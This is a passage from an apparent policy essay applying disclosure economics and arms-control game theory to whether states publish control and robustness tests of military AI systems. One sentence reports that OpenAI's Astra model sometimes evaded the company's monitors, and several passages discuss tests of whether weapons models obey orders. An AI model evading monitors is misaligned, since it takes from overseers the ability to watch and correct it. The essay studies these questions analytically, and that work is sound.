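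The threshold is twice the cost because silent states make silence more attractive to one another. If the cost is 0.3, a state with a result below 0.3 would not publish even if the rival treated silence as a zero. Because those states are silent, the rival's estimate of a silent state's result is 0.15 instead of zero, so states with results up to 0.45 also prefer silence. Their silence raises the estimate to 0.225 and the threshold to 0.525, and the process continues until the threshold reaches 0.6.

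The cost of disclosure might be 0.1 for a control test that used ordinary commercial software and missions with no military significance, because a rival would learn little about the weapon from a report on it. A state with a result of 0.15 would stay silent, since publishing would leave it with 0.05 and silence would leave it with 0.1. But most states would publish, and the rival would be right to infer that those that stayed silent had poor results.

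The hypothetical cyber command might face a cost nearer 0.3, because it has to reveal some of its model's capability to make the control result convincing. Suppose its result is 0.55, slightly better than average. Publishing would give it 0.25 and silence gives it 0.3, so it stays silent even though the rival will underrate it. At this cost, one in six silent states has a better-than-average result.

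The cost could reach 0.5 if an honest report would show the rival how to make the model exceed its orders, or how to defend against its attacks. Even a state with a perfect result would then gain nothing by publishing. More generally, Smith shows that nobody discloses once the cost equals or exceeds the gap between the best possible result and the average one. Silence then doesn't change what the rival believes.

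The doubling depends on the assumption that results are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but the general pattern does not. Zhu reports that Verrecchia's model, which uses a bell-shaped distribution, also has a single threshold that rises with the cost and disappears when the cost is zero. Both versions assume that the cost is the same for every result, which is doubtful for weapons because a more capable system may be more costly to reveal.

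### Would a state rather never publish?

Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, found that businesses disclose more than is best for society and that a government should subsidize sales without disclosure. He cautioned that these results seemed to depend on special features of the model, in particular that sellers could not misrepresent quality.

Smith's account of the fixed-cost model helps explain how disclosure can be wasteful. Rational investors are right on average whether or not companies disclose, so disclosure doesn't raise the average company's price, but the companies that disclose still pay for it. Likewise, in the example above, a cost of 0.3 leads 40% of states to publish, for an average cost of 0.12 per state. The rival's average estimate is still 0.5, the same as if no state had published. Before it knew its own result, a state would therefore prefer to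 commit to never publishing.

A strict classification rule could keep a government's silence from being a sign of bad news, if the government adopted the rule before it ran any tests and applied it to every result. But a government that makes such a rule can usually make exceptions to it, and would be tempted to make one for an excellent result. A rival that expected exceptions would become suspicious again if the government stayed silent.

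The case for permanent silence also leaves out much of the value of reassurance. Proof that a weapon is obedient can benefit both sides, but in the model one state gains reputation only when another loses it. Smith notes that a proprietary cost to a company may likewise not be a loss to society, because competitors can gain from what the company discloses.

A state might instead publish late. Zhu suggests that the proprietary cost may fall with time, which would lower the threshold for disclosure and could help explain why some companies delay their reports. Managers may also delay bad news in the hope that later good news will offset it. A government could release tests of a retired model at little risk, but they would be less reassuring to a rival worried about its replacement.

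### What a rival can infer from silence

A ministry may not need a precise estimate of a silent state's result, and may only want to know whether the result is bad. Suppose that half of all states have bad results and stay silent. A share s of the states with good results also stay silent, for security reasons. Out of 100 states, 50 are silent with bad results and 50s are silent with good ones. The chance that a silent state has a bad result is therefore 50/(50 + 50s), or

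1/(1 + s).

If every state with a good result discloses it, s is 0 and the chance that a silent state has a bad result is 100%. If half of them stay silent, 50 of the 75 silent states have bad results, or 67%. If nine in ten stay silent, 50 of the 95 silent states have bad results, or 53%, barely more than the rival's initial estimate of 50%.

A state with bad results can therefore cite security, saying that it would publish if doing so did not help its enemies. Many states with good results would say the same, and a rival cannot disprove the claim without seeing the secret. The excuse is often true, and the more often it is true, the better it works. States with good results suffer, because a rival that cannot tell them apart from states with bad results will overestimate the chance that they are hiding something.

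The conclusion also depends on what the ministry believed beforehand. With s still at 0.5, a ministry that thought only one state in five had bad results would put the chance that a silent state has them at 33%. If it had thought four in five did, it would put the chance at 89%. A ministry that already distrusts its rival can therefore reason correctly from its prior belief and treat silence as near-confirmation of bad results.

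An observer can interpret a state's silence somewhat better by looking at which facts it keeps secret. A state that is really concerned about security should be most secretive about results that would help an enemy, and more willing to publish facts that would not, such as whether it tests for obedience at all or who reviews the failures. If it withholds those as well, security is a less convincing explanation. But officials also classify things out of habit or because of disputes between agencies, as may have happened at CAISI. Treating every refusal as an admission can be a serious mistake, as it was when other governments misread Iraq's refusals before the 2003 war.

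### Do readers treat silence as bad news?

The theory assumes that readers are as suspicious of silence as they should be. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption in a two-player laboratory game. A sender had private information and could disclose or withhold it. A receiver then had to act on the disclosure or the lack of one. Disclosure was free, so in theory only senders with the worst information had no reason to disclose.

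Senders disclosed favorable information but withheld unfavorable information, so unraveling was incomplete. Jin and colleagues also asked the players what they believed. How much senders withheld was strongly related to how they expected receivers to act, and their expectations were accurate on average, so it is unlikely that they withheld information merely because they misunderstood the game. Receivers acted in line with their beliefs, but many were "insufficiently skeptical" of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

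A state can hide a bad result even if only some of its rival's officials are credulous. Suppose again that results lie between 0 and 1 and disclosure has no cost, but a share k of the officials assume that a silent state has an average result, while the rest reason correctly. If the state cares about the officials' average opinion, its disclosure threshold is k/(1 + k). When half of the officials are credulous, states with results below a third stay silent. This is the same threshold as when a quarter of states have no result, although here every state has one.

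Intelligence analysts are presumably more suspicious than players in a laboratory, since their job requires it. The finding about feedback is harder to dismiss. Players who learn what the sender was hiding can correct their beliefs in the next round, but a defense ministry may wait decades for a rival's archives to open, and by then the systems will be obsolete.

Distrust can also produce the opposite error. The skepticism in Milgrom's model is correct because his salesman has no good reason to conceal anything. An analyst who applied it to a state with a high cost of disclosure would be too suspicious. In the example with a cost of 0.3, the correct estimate for a silent state is 0.3, and an analyst who assumed zero would underestimate nearly every silent state.

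### What companies keep from competitors

Companies provide evidence from outside the laboratory, because some readers of their reports are competitors. Smith reviews several studies in which managers clearly had information and withheld it.

American companies must file important contracts with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial regulator, but they frequently redact parts of them. Verrecchia and Weber (2006) and Boone and colleagues (2016) studied companies that do this. A redaction is unusually good evidence about motive in one respect, because it shows that the information exists, so the company cannot be silent merely because it has nothing to report.

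Gow, Larcker and Zakolyukina (2021) studied conference calls in which managers take questions about their companies. Managers sometimes refused to answer questions that asked for amounts of money, places or times. The researchers attributed this to a reluctance to reveal proprietary information, which fits because such details could help a competitor. An enemy planner would want similar details about a weapon.

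There is also research on whether companies patent their inventions. A patent protects an invention but requires the company to describe it publicly. Smith cites Glaeser (2018) and Saidi and Zaldokas (2021) on technologies that companies were known to possess because an SEC rule requires them to disclose that such technologies exist, though not how they work. A government could similarly publish a list of the tests it runs but not the results. Its rival would then know that silence about a listed test did not mean the test had never been run.

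Other findings are harder to interpret. In 2007, Berger and Hann studied companies that report overall profits but withhold the profits of individual divisions, which managers could see in their internal accounts. They attributed the silence to proprietary costs and to agency costs, which arise when managers serve their own interests at the owners' expense. A manager might hide a very profitable division from competitors, or a failing one from shareholders. Similarly, a defense official might classify a test result to protect a weapon or to protect the official who bought it.

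Attempts to link the size of the cost to the amount of disclosure have also given mixed results. A large new factory, for instance, gives managers more to hide from competitors, but investors know that the managers have more information about it and become more suspicious if they hear nothing. Because the cost encourages silence and the suspicion encourages disclosure, a researcher who simply compares companies with large and small projects may find either effect, or neither. Secret weapons programs would pose the same problem, since rivals are most suspicious of the programs that are most damaging to reveal.

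Some companies also disclose when the simple models predict silence. Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma (2020) found that voluntary disclosure models could not account for how often managers forecast bad news. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for candor, or may fear lawsuits if bad news comes out late. OpenAI's admission that its Astra model sometimes evaded the company's monitors could have had a similar motive. Fear of lawsuits is unlikely to move a military command, but a state that expected to negotiate with the same rival for many years might benefit from a reputation for candor.

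### Cost or credulity?

Readers' credulity can explain why states withhold bad results, but not why they withhold good ones. Even a completely credulous rival assumes that a silent state's result is average, so a state with a better-than-average result would gain by publishing it if disclosure had no cost. The same holds when the rival is unsure whether a result exists. A fixed cost of disclosure can explain silence about good results too. In the example with evenly spread results, any cost above 0.25 keeps some better-than-average results secret, and a cost of 0.5 keeps them all secret.

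Evidence of whether silent parties were hiding good or bad news would therefore help to tell the two explanations apart, but outsiders rarely get it. Jin and colleagues' senders mostly hid bad news, as expected when there is no cost of disclosure. The corporate studies show that managers withhold information they certainly have, often information that competitors could use, but a redacted line in a contract does not show whether the missing information was good or bad news.

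For a state's military AI results, the cost of disclosure is a more plausible explanation than credulity. The reader is a professional adversary, unlikely to give a silent state the benefit of the doubt, and informing it could do very great harm. Credulity probably matters more when the public is judging an AI company's silence. These are judgments about which model fits, and the models are simple. Verrecchia (2001) wrote in *Essays on Disclosure* that the field had no unifying theory, and called its models "highly idiosyncratic (and highly stylized)".

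A disclosure cost and credulous readers can together keep more states silent than the cost alone. With a cost c of 0.1 and fully skeptical readers, a fifth of states stay silent. If a share k of readers is credulous, the threshold for disclosure becomes (2c + k)/(1 + k), so when half are credulous, 47% of states stay silent. A modest security concern can then keep nearly half of all results secret, including many that states would have published if all readers were skeptical.

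## What if the cost depends on what was found and how the rival responds?

Assuming a fixed cost of disclosure makes more sense for an auditor's fee than for the loss of a military secret. Smith gives the example of a company that has a good idea of its carbon emissions but must hire an auditor to convince investors. The auditor would presumably charge about the same whether the emissions were high or low.

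The harm from publishing a result depends on the result itself and on what a rival's military decides to do after reading it. If the hypothetical cyber command reported that its model had broken into the test network in 2 of 20 attempts, the rival might do nothing. If it reported 14 of 20, the rival might rebuild its own networks, and the model would lose much of its value.

### When some results cost more to publish

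A small change to the even-spread example allows the cost to vary. A state with result x still gets x minus the cost if it publishes and t/2 if it stays silent, where t is the disclosure threshold. The two versions below are illustrations, not estimates of real costs.

Suppose first that proof of good control also proves capability, because a model that behaves well in very hard missions must be good enough to attempt them. A better result then costs more to publish. Let the cost be c + kx, where k measures how much capability the proof gives away. A state exactly at the threshold must find publishing and silence equally good, so t − c − kt = t/2, and

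t = 2c/(1 − 2k).

Robustness findings may have the opposite pattern. A state whose safeguards failed badly would have to describe the failures, while a state whose safeguards held would have little to describe. Let the cost be c + m(1 − x), which is highest for the worst result. The same reasoning gives

t = (c + m)/(0.5 + m).

The table shows the share of states that stay silent when c is 0.1.

| Value of k or m | Good results cost more: c + kx | Bad results cost more: c + m(1 − x) |
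|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 25% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 43% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 100% | 56% |

When k or m is 0.3, half of all states stay silent in either version, but publishing a perfect result costs 0.4 if good results cost more to publish and only 0.1 if bad ones do. When k reaches 0.4, publishing a perfect result costs 0.5, which is the most the state could gain by it, so disclosure ends. If bad results cost more, states still publish the best results however large m becomes, as long as c is below 0.5.

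A rival should therefore interpret silence about control differently from silence about robustness. With k at 0.4, even states with excellent control stay silent, so the rival should assume a silent state has an average result of 0.5. With m at 0.4, only states with poorer results stay silent, so the rival should lower its estimate to about 0.28.

The cyber command's control test could have both kinds of cost, since good behavior on hard missions reveals skill and the three bad trials reveal a flaw. If k and m are equal, the two effects cancel and the cost is the same for every result. A fixed cost may then, by coincidence, be a reasonable approximation.

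A cost that rises with the result does not by itself stop unraveling. If c is zero, the first formula gives a threshold of zero for any k below 0.5. Verrecchia found something similar in a model of two companies that make the same product, where only one knows how strong demand will be. If that company announces strong demand, its competitor makes more and the price falls. It still discloses everything it knows, because it wants to raise its current market value and investors take silence as a sign of weak demand. As with a fixed cost, the company would have preferred to commit to silence in advance.

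For states, c is unlikely to be zero. Letting outsiders check even a terrible result means showing them something about how the military works.

### A rival that chooses whether to react

In these examples the harm changes gradually with the result. But governments often face a yes-or-no choice, such as whether to begin an expensive program of countermeasures. The accounting scholar Alfred Wagenhofer modeled this kind of choice in 1990, and Suijs (1999) restated and extended his work in *Costly Disclosures in a Voluntary Disclosure Model with an Opponent*.

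In Wagenhofer's model, a company knows its own value and can either publish it truthfully or stay silent. It wants investors to think its value is high. But an opponent, such as a competitor, is also watching. If the opponent believes the value has reached a certain level, it will take an action that harms the company. Publishing itself costs nothing.

Wagenhofer found that full disclosure is always a possible equilibrium and complete silence never is. Under some conditions there is also an equilibrium in which companies hide bad news and some good news.

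Suppose a high result earns a state respect but also shows that its weapon is capable. The rival will rebuild its networks if it estimates the result at 0.7 or more, which would lower the state's payoff by 0.5. In one equilibrium, states with results below 0.4 or between 0.7 and 0.9 stay silent. Their average result is 0.4, so the rival leaves its networks alone when a state stays silent.

No state can then do better by changing its choice. A state with a result of 0.5 publishes, because that doesn't provoke the rival and 0.5 is more than the 0.4 it would get by staying silent. A state with a result of 0.8 stays silent, because the rival's reaction to publication would leave it with only 0.3. A state with a result of 0.95 publishes despite the reaction, because it is left with 0.45. If the reaction took away 0.6 instead of 0.5, there would be an equilibrium in which only states with results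 between about 0.47 and 0.7 published, and even a perfect result stayed secret.

Strong states can hide only because weak ones are silent too. If every silent state had a result between 0.7 and 0.9, the rival would treat silence as a sign of strength and rebuild its networks.

Full disclosure is also an equilibrium with the same numbers. If the rival assumes that a silent state has a result of zero, every state above zero does better by publishing. The model therefore doesn't predict whether strong states will hide, because that depends on how each government expects the other to interpret silence. Two hostile governments could easily misjudge this.

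Suijs added a fixed cost of publishing to Wagenhofer's model and found that any such cost, however small, rules out full disclosure. A small fixed cost can even keep every state from publishing. Suppose publishing costs 0.1, the rival reacts to an estimate of 0.55 or more, and the reaction costs the state at least 0.4. If no state publishes, the rival estimates every result at 0.5 and does not react. A state with a result just below 0.55 would get only about 0.45 by publishing, and a state with a perfect result would get at most 0.5, so no state gains by publishing. Without the rival's reaction, a fixed cost of 0.1 would keep only a fifth of states from publishing.

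Staying silent can provoke the rival. Suppose publishing still costs 0.1, but the rival now reacts to an estimate as low as 0.3, and its reaction costs the state 0.6. In one equilibrium, states between 0.3 and 0.5 stay silent and suffer the reaction anyway, while the weakest states publish so that the rival will leave them alone. A government with a poor cyber model might publish for this reason if a nervous rival were considering a preemptive attack.

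*Financial disclosure policy in an entry game* (Darrough and Stoughton, 1990) studies a company that wants to keep a competitor out of its market. As Smith explains, the company's value is either high or low. If the competitor is already optimistic or can enter cheaply, it will probably enter whatever the company does, so the company discloses to impress investors. If the competitor is pessimistic or entry is expensive, disclosure may determine whether it enters, and the company may be better off staying silent.

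A state likewise gains little by hiding a capability that its rival already expects and is preparing for. AISI's Zero Energy results are public, so a state that admitted to having a model of similar ability might not change its rival's plans much. Revealing that the model had defeated a live security team could change them a great deal.

According to Smith, perhaps the most important question is whether good news for a company is also good news for its competitors. A company is happy to disclose a cost advantage that nobody else can copy, because the news tends to make competitors cut back, but it has a reason to hide strong demand for everyone's products, because that news encourages them to expand. Similarly, a state might discourage a race by proving that its model benefits from data or computing power that its rival lacks, but proving that a cheap training method works would invite imitation.

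Medium-sized programs may disclose most often, because a larger military program attracts more suspicion when it stays silent but also has more to lose by publishing. Suppose that programs cannot prove they have no result, and that small programs have a 20% chance of having one and a disclosure cost of 0.1. About 9% of small programs then publish, since most have no result. The share rises to 16% for medium programs, with a 60% chance and a cost of 0.3. It falls to 8% for large programs, with a 90% chance and a cost of 0.45, because most of them have a result but would lose too much by disclosing it.

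All these results depend on their assumptions. In one family of models that Smith reviews, companies with information about demand keep it secret if they compete by choosing how much to produce, and share it if they compete by setting prices. They do the opposite if the information is about their own costs. It is not obvious which of these cases rival militaries resemble.

### When a state wants its rival to know

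A state may want its rival to react, for example by abandoning an attack, but it cannot deter the rival with a weapon the rival doesn't know about. Yet revealing some weapons can make them less effective. An enemy that learns about a new tank still has to fight it, but if it learns about a flaw in its own software, it can repair the flaw, and an attack that relied on it may stop working entirely. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) calls weapons and techniques that depend on secrecy in this way clandestine capabilities.

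Simply announcing such a capability may not work, because the rival may not believe it. Demonstrating the capability would be more convincing, but would also help the rival find a countermeasure. Green and Long quote Robert Work, a former US deputy defense secretary, on how the Pentagon decides what to keep secret: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage."

Green and Long suggest that a state deciding which capabilities to reveal should consider whether it has other ways to do the same job and how easily the rival could find and apply a countermeasure. The easier a capability is to replace and the harder it is for the rival to counter, the more willing the state should be to reveal it.

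The United States tracked Soviet missile submarines for much of the Cold War, but its secrecy about this varied. In *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (International Security, 2021), Austin Long explained that American officials kept the capability secret in the 1960s because it gave them warning of a major war that they had few other ways to get, and because they expected the Soviets to be able to fix the problem if they learned of it. After a spy ring in the US Navy betrayed the secret, the Soviets built longer-range missiles and kept their submarines closer to home, where they could protect them.

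By the 1980s the United States had regained some of this ability and was confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quieter submarines. Senior naval officers discussed it openly in testimony to Congress. Long said they did this to convince the Soviets that competing with American military industry was hopeless, and he considered the policy fairly effective.

The value of revealing a capability also depends on timing. Long argued that in a major war, a state will simply use what it has. If it reveals a capability in order to end a crisis, the rival may back down, repair the weakness and return to the dispute two years later. He thought revealing a capability was most useful in peacetime, when a state can influence what its rival builds and secure lasting political gains.

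Concealment can also be dangerous because two states that both hide their strengths may both expect to win, which makes deterrence more likely to fail. Yet a strong state may still pretend to be weak during a crisis, as the political scientist Branislav Slantchev found in *Feigning Weakness* (2010). He modeled a state that wants its opponent to believe it is strong while they bargain, but to be unprepared if they fight. A rival therefore cannot safely assume that a state is weak just because it has made no show of strength.

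Weak states can also benefit from doubt about their weapons. *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (2008), by Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström, models a small power that may have dangerous weapons and refuses inspections. The small power has less reason to build the weapons because doubt can substitute for having them. But the same doubt protects hostile governments that do build them. If this applies to AI, pressing a weak state to disclose its test results could expose its bluff and lead it to try to build the real capability.

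### Which AI capabilities survive being known?

Green and Long's two considerations can be used to roughly estimate the expected loss from revealing a capability. Let V be the capability's value in a war, u the share of that value that nothing else could replace, and r the chance that the rival finds a countermeasure in time. The expected loss is then about r × u × V. The state should expect to lose 81% of the value if r and u are both 0.9, but only 4% if both are 0.2. It should reveal the capability if the political gain is greater than the expected loss.

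A single software flaw that an AI model has found in a rival's network is close to the first case. The rival may be able to fix it by changing a few lines of code, and the state may have no other way in. Publishing the model's record of how it broke in would reveal the flaw.

The general ability to find such flaws is much harder to counter. A rival that learned of it would know it needed better security, but not which flaws to fix first, and improving all its important software could take years. A state could demonstrate this ability on a test network without identifying a weakness in a real one. The demonstration might deter some attacks, but it would also encourage the rival to invest in defense and build a similar model.

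Drone guidance is less suited to disclosure, at least in detail. If a military found a way past camouflage or decoys, which the models in Anthropic's tests still had trouble with, a rival that learned of this could switch to another countermeasure quite cheaply. The military would do better to keep secret which conditions its drones could handle.

Locating soldiers from their social media posts is an intermediate case. Several commercial models can already do it to some extent, so a state reveals little by admitting that it can too. The rival could order its troops to post more carefully, but the order would be hard to enforce because thousands of soldiers would have to change their habits, and their old posts may still be available. The announcement might help the rival's commanders persuade them to be careful.

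A rival usually can't defeat a weapon just by knowing that it reliably follows orders, unless the rival also learns how to make it disobey.

A state can sometimes show what a weapon does without showing how it works. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, suggests revealing that a missile can hit ships from a given distance while withholding the technical details. According to Green and Long, the United States let the Soviets know in the 1980s that its stealth aircraft worked but apparently fed them false information about the technology. In 1988 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had no evidence that the Soviets had built a countermeasure.

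This works less well for a safety result that a rival is supposed to verify. The more freely the rival can check the evidence, the harder it is to hide the mechanism. A government known for planting false technical information will also find it harder to convince anyone that its tests are honest.

Impressive evidence may mislead even if nobody intends it to. Holmes recounts the strategist Edward Luttwak's observation that Soviet warships carried their weapons and antennas in plain view and looked formidable, while American ships with better technology kept their missiles inside the hull. A high score on a well-known AI benchmark could similarly impress foreign officials more than a better model tested only in secret.

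Secrecy can weaken the state's own forces as well. Holmes points out that crews who never practice with a secret weapon in realistic conditions may use it badly. Green and Long report that even in classified war games, many participants lack clearance for the relevant programs, so they must trust that the weapons exist and work, which one American war-gamer compared to "magic pixie dust." Commanders who know an AI system only in this way would struggle to judge when to rely on it.

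### Does publicity make a race safer?

Revealing capabilities can also affect how carefully states build their systems. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much safety to sacrifice for speed. The team with the highest combined skill and speed wins, and the less safety it has chosen, the more likely its system is to cause a disaster. In the model, the danger rises as the teams learn more about one another's capabilities, and even about their own.

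A two-team version shows why. Each team's skill is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill plus 1 minus its safety. If it wins, the chance of avoiding disaster equals its safety level. Each team considers losing as bad as a disaster.

If neither team knows any skill level, even its own, both choose full safety and there is no risk. If each knows only its own skill, it chooses a safety level equal to half that skill, and the average chance of disaster is 33%. If both skill levels are public, the average chance rises to 42%.

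The increase comes from close races. When skills are public, the weaker team can try to catch up by abandoning all safety. The stronger team can then keep only as much safety as its lead allows. Suppose the teams have skills of 1.6 and 1.4. With private information, the stronger team wins with a safety level of 0.8, so the chance of disaster is 20%. With public information, its safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

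Publicity helps when one team is far ahead. If the weaker team's skill were 0.4 instead of 1.4, the stronger team would know it could win without cutting corners, so it would choose full safety. In this version of the model, publicity makes a race safer if the weaker team has less than half the stronger team's skill, and riskier if it has more. The two cases are equally likely, but publicity adds more risk in close races than it removes in lopsided ones.

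The safety level also depends on how hostile the teams are to each other. If each team considered a victory by the other only half as bad as a disaster, a team with a lead of 0.2 would choose a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2. Evidence that made two governments less afraid of each other's AI could therefore reduce the danger, even if it also revealed that they were nearly tied.

The model leaves out much of what governments could do with the information. They might negotiate, steal each other's work or give up the race, and they might disagree about who was ahead. The model also assumes a single decisive winner, which is doubtful for most military technology. But it identifies a risk in publishing detailed capability results to reassure a rival of similar strength. A government deciding whether to publish may not know if its rival is close behind, because the rival may be hiding its own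 results.

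## Why can transparency make an arms agreement impossible?

Besides deciding individually what to publish, hostile governments can agree to limit their weapons and let each other check compliance, but they seldom do. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, found this puzzling because weapons are so expensive. In 2016 the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries, or 2.2% of its economic output.

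A state arms to get better terms in its disputes, by fighting or by threatening to fight. If both sides can foresee the terms that arming would produce, they could agree to those terms now and save the money. Suppose two states each expect to hold half of a territory worth 100 after spending 10 on weapons. Each would end up with 40, whereas each would have 50 if they divided the territory in half without arming.

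Coe and Vaynman accept that each side fears the other will sign an agreement and secretly break it, but they don't think this fear can explain why agreements fail. A state can't easily prove how determined it is to fight, but it can prove that it isn't building tanks by letting foreign inspectors look wherever they like. If inspectors would catch any cheating at once, neither side would have to trust the other. That leaves the question of why a state that intends to comply would refuse to admit them.

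### The game

Coe and Vaynman address this question with a game between two states, only one of which can build a new weapon. This arming state is in much the same position as a reporting state, since it decides how much to show. Its rival is the monitor. In every period, the two states must divide something they both want, worth 1 in total.

The monitor moves first. It can propose a division or take a costly action that ends the game, such as an invasion, sanctions, support for a coup or an arms buildup of its own. If it proposes a division, the arming state chooses whether to open itself to inspection, then accepts or rejects the offer. Rejection also leads to conflict. If the arming state accepts, it decides whether to work secretly on the weapon. If the work succeeds, everyone learns that the weapon exists. If it fails, the monitor may or may not detect the attempt before the next period.

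Inspections make the monitor more likely to detect violations. They create a tradeoff between transparency and security because they may also give the monitor information that would help it in a conflict. For example, inspectors can recruit spies or note which buildings to bomb.

The table gives a simplified version of Coe and Vaynman's symbols, with illustrative values.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
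|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight both states give to the next period, compared with this one | 0.9 |
| T | Total value of this period and all later ones, 1/(1 − δ) | 10 |
| k | Cost of one attempt to arm | 0.1 |
| λ | Chance that one attempt succeeds | 0.1 |
| τ | Chance that the monitor detects a failed attempt | Depends on openness |
| W | Value of a conflict to the arming state once it has the weapon | 8 |
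| N | What the arming state gets if there is no deal | 3.5 |
| X | Value of a conflict to the monitor, before the other side has the weapon | 4 if the other side is closed, more if it is open |
| S | What the two states save between them by making a deal | 0.53 |

Without a deal, the arming state stays closed and keeps trying to build the weapon, and the monitor has to decide whether to stop it. In the example, a conflict would leave the monitor with 4 and the arming state with 3.5, or 7.5 in total. The monitor tolerates the arming because that leaves them about 9.5 to divide. A deal would save another 0.53, the expected cost of all the attempts.

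In their online appendix, Coe and Vaynman point out that the arming state stays closed because the monitor could use what it learned from inspections to attack more effectively or drive a harder bargain. The arming state isn't trying to hide its weapons program, since both states know that it will arm.

### When spies are enough

In a closed deal, the arming state promises not to arm, the monitor offers it a more generous division in return, and the monitor relies on its own intelligence to check. Coe and Vaynman's Proposition 2 gives the condition for such a deal:

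δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − N) − k

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. A state that arms successfully gains W − N, but the attempt succeeds only with probability λ, the benefit arrives one period later, and the attempt costs k. In the example, the right-hand side is about 0.31.

The left-hand side is what the arming state risks by cheating. S is the largest reward the monitor can offer for compliance, because the monitor would do better without the deal if it gave away more than the deal saves. The arming state loses this reward if its attempt succeeds, since everyone then knows about the weapon, or if the attempt fails and the monitor detects it. The expression in brackets is the combined chance of these two outcomes.

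If the monitor detects half of all failed attempts, the expected loss is 0.26 and cheating is worthwhile. If it detects 70%, the expected loss rises to 0.35 and cheating is no longer worthwhile. The two sides of the condition are equal when τ is about 0.6. This is the transparency requirement, the lowest level of monitoring at which cheating would not be worthwhile.

The required detection rate rises with the value of the weapon. If W were 8.5 instead of 8, the monitor would have to detect about 71% of attempts. Coe and Vaynman give the example of a state skilled at nuclear engineering. An agreement that allows it a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than one that allows it none, because a few secret weapons would change the balance of power less. A weapon's physical form also affects how easy it is to monitor. Spies can watch a warship under construction, but a cyber weapon of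 similar importance is small and looks like ordinary software.

An arms agreement avoids the transparency-security tradeoff when states can verify it using intelligence they already collect. Vaynman explains in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that satellites photograph an adversary's bases whether or not there is a treaty, so using the same photographs to check compliance creates no new danger for the state being watched.

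### When a deal needs inspectors

Suppose instead that the monitor's spies would detect nothing. The states then need an open deal, in which the arming state admits inspectors or cooperates in some other way. Proposition 3 sets two conditions for this. One is the condition for a closed deal, with τ now raised by inspection and with allowance for the fact that the monitor might punish cheating by attacking while the other side is still open. The other is new:

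1 + δX + δ[λW + (1 − λ)N] − k ≤ T

The total value, T, must give each state at least as much as it could get by breaking the deal openly. The 1 is the value of the current period, which the states divide before either can break the deal. The monitor could get δX by attacking in the next period, before the arming state has closed itself off again. The remaining terms are what the arming state could get by expelling the inspectors and then trying to arm. It would pay k, and in the next period it would either have the weapon, with probability λ, or be back to having no deal.

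In the example, T is 10, which leaves 9 after the current period. The arming state could get about 3.5 by expelling the inspectors, so the monitor can have at most 5.5. That keeps the monitor from attacking only if X is no more than about 6.2. Attacking a closed opponent is worth 4 to the monitor, so inspections can raise that value somewhat without ruining the deal. The security requirement is the level of openness at which X reaches 6.2. It is the highest level of monitoring at which the monitor would still rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned.

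Let openness run from 0, where the monitor detects nothing, to 1, where it is certain to detect cheating. A deal requires openness of at least 0.6 and an X of no more than 6.2. If the tradeoff is mild, and each additional 0.1 of openness raises X by 0.27, X reaches 6.2 when openness is 0.8, so any level between 0.6 and 0.8 supports a deal. If the arming state keeps more secrets in the places that inspectors visit, and each 0.1 of openness raises X by 0.54, X reaches 6.2 when openness is only 0.4. No deal is possible because that is below the required 0.6.

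| Openness | Would the arming state cheat? | Would the monitor attack if the tradeoff is mild? | If it is severe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Yes | No | No |
| 0.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.7 | No | No | Yes |
| 0.9 | No | Yes | Yes |

Once attacking an open opponent becomes the monitor's best way to punish cheating, the strength of that threat also affects how much monitoring the deal needs. The example leaves out this effect.

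The secrets near an inspection site can matter as much as what the inspectors are looking for. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a nuclear bomb, with a ban on turning existing material into bombs. Inspectors could check the first ban at a fairly small number of large plants. Turning material into bombs is quick and resembles ordinary explosives testing, so to check the second ban they might have to visit many military bases. The second ban therefore needs more intrusive inspections in more sensitive places.

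Better monitoring technology doesn't necessarily ease the tradeoff between transparency and security. In *Proving the Negative*, an analysis of possible limits on AI training, Daley (2026) argues that the same software that helps a monitor spot a forbidden training run also helps it infer other things from the data, such as how quickly a country could assemble computing power. If the monitor's ability to infer secrets improves faster than its ability to detect cheating, a mild tradeoff can become severe.

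### A promise the monitor can't keep

A deal can fail even when the arming state is willing to comply and the monitor sincerely promises not to misuse what it learns. Once inspectors have found a weakness, the monitor may do better by exploiting it, and no court can hold it to its promise. Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem. The arming state anticipates it and refuses to admit the inspectors, so the monitor cannot tell whether the arming state is complying.

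A third party that both sides trusted could help by reporting only whether the state had complied. Negotiators can also limit where inspectors go and what they measure. But Vaynman notes that such limits don't help when the same fact both proves compliance and exposes a weakness, as the location of a military base can.

Coe and Vaynman show that without the tradeoff, the two states can always make a deal, however tempting it is to cheat. Suppose detection is certain and inspections reveal only whether a state is arming, so that X stays at 4. If the arming state cheats, the monitor knows at once and responds exactly as it would have without a deal. Signing therefore gives the arming state no military advantage, while keeping the deal saves both sides money. Inspections don't have to be perfect, and in the example 0.6 is enough.

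Coe and Vaynman's result assumes that periods are short, so a state can't make much progress before the monitor reacts. Without that assumption, "always" is too strong. If the cost of an attempt in the example fell from 0.1 to 0.05, there would be no deal even with certain detection. The deal would save less, so the monitor would have a smaller reward to offer, and the arming state would still have a 10% chance of finishing the weapon before anyone could respond. Even perfect inspection may therefore not make a deal possible if the weapon is cheap and very quick to make.

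### Where the cost of disclosure comes from

Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu note in *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) that the disclosure models of Jovanovic and Verrecchia simply assume that publishing has a cost. In Coe and Vaynman's game, which explains the cost when the reader is a military rival, disclosure harms the information's owner because the rival can't commit to leaving the information unused. If the rival could, the hypothetical cyber command could let foreign experts repeat its tests for little more than the cost of their travel.

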